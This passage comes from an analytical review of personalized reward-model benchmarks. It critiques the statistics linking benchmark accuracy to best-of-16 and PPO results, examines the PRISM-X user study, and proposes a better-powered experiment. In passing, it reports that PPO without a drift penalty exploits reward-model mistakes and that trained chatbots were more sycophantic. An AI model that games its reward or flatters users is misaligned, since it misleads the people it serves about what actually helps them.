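| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The Spearman correlation between accuracy and grade was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With PersonalRewardBench's Chatbot Arena data, it was 0.09 for best-of-16 and 0.03 for PPO, and with its PRISM data, 0.09 and 0.14. The researchers conclude that their benchmark lets developers choose a reward model "with confidence".

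Six models are far too few to support that. Two unrelated rankings of six models would have a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time, and at least 0.26 about a third of the time. A correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant. The researchers respond that they measured each model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per topic. That makes each accuracy fairly precise, but the correlation is still computed from only six models.

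The benchmark also ranked one model far too low. InternLM2 1.8B came last, with accuracy close to chance, yet it was second best at both practical tasks.

The most impressive figures come from NDCG, a measure that gives much more weight to the top of a ranking. The benchmark scored 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for PersonalRewardBench. But with six models, a ranking that puts the best one first scores at least 0.90 even if the other five are in reverse order. So almost all of the 0.92 comes from ranking InternLM2 7B first, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

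The comparison also favors the new benchmark. The chatbot answered the benchmark's own questions, and the grader used the same rubrics that had defined the preferred answers. Scores on PersonalRewardBench were used to predict results on questions and criteria from a different source. The grader agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the new benchmark's pairs, but those pairs were much easier to judge than 16 attempts by one small chatbot, because one answer in each pair followed the rubric and the other avoided it.

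The PPO results are also erratic. Two of the six trained chatbots got lower average grades than the untrained one. The chatbot trained with Skywork 8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 and 0.02 on the other two topics. The researchers had switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, and without that penalty, training can more easily exploit a reward model's mistakes.

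As in the benchmark's main results, the reward models had no information about the user, so the experiment can't show whether more accurate personalization leads to better answers.

### When the users judge for themselves

*PRISM-X* comes closest to the missing test. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to talk with four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama model, and the second was a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers trained the third on the pooled choices of all PRISM participants. They trained the fourth on the same choices but added a learned vector for each participant.

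Participants preferred the opening answer from the personalized chatbot 31.8% of the time, from the pooled one 28.5%, from the unmodified one 22.0% and from the prompted one 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the personalized chatbot 5.8 points higher than the unmodified one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled one 4.3 points higher. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from training on everyone's choices. The 1.5-point difference between the two trained chatbots was statistically significant, but participants' rankings of the same conversations didn't show a significant difference.

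Length explains part of the trained chatbots' advantage. Their opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified chatbot and 262 for the prompted one, and an answer's odds of being chosen rose by 57% for each extra 100 characters. The trained chatbots were also more sycophantic, and participants favored sycophantic answers, so the answer Ana prefers today may not be the one that serves her best.

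*PRISM-X* also shows the risk of replacing users with a language model. GPT-4o, playing each participant, read the same four conversations and identified that person's favorite chatbot 40% of the time, where chance is 25%. Participants' own ratings matched the favorite in their rankings 69% of the time. The overall popularity of the four chatbots among simulated participants had a correlation of 0.99 with their popularity among real ones. However, the simulated participants put the pooled chatbot ahead of the personalized one, while the real participants did the opposite, and this is the only comparison that isolates personalization.

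The experiment doesn't settle whether accuracy matters, because the researchers trained the chatbots directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. A direct test would use reward models that differ in how accurately they predict the participants' earlier choices. A participant would ask a new question, one chatbot would write a set of answers, and each reward model would pick from that set. The participant would then compare the picks without knowing which model made them. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) shows that such a test is practical on a small scale. In one condition, people judged selections from 20 answers or 40 images by their own preferences, without knowing which method had made each selection.

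The test would also need answers chosen at random, by a global reward model, and by a personalized reward model given another user's information. Keeping the answers similar in length would prevent verbosity from deciding the result, and repeating some comparisons would show how consistent the participants are. About 20 reward models would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.45 between accuracy and satisfaction.

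The main obstacle to testing whether higher accuracy leads to better answers is the number of judgments required. When *PRISM-X* participants chose between opening answers from the personalized and pooled chatbots, they chose the personalized one 53% of the time. An experiment would need about 2,600 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference that small, and more if each participant made several comparisons.
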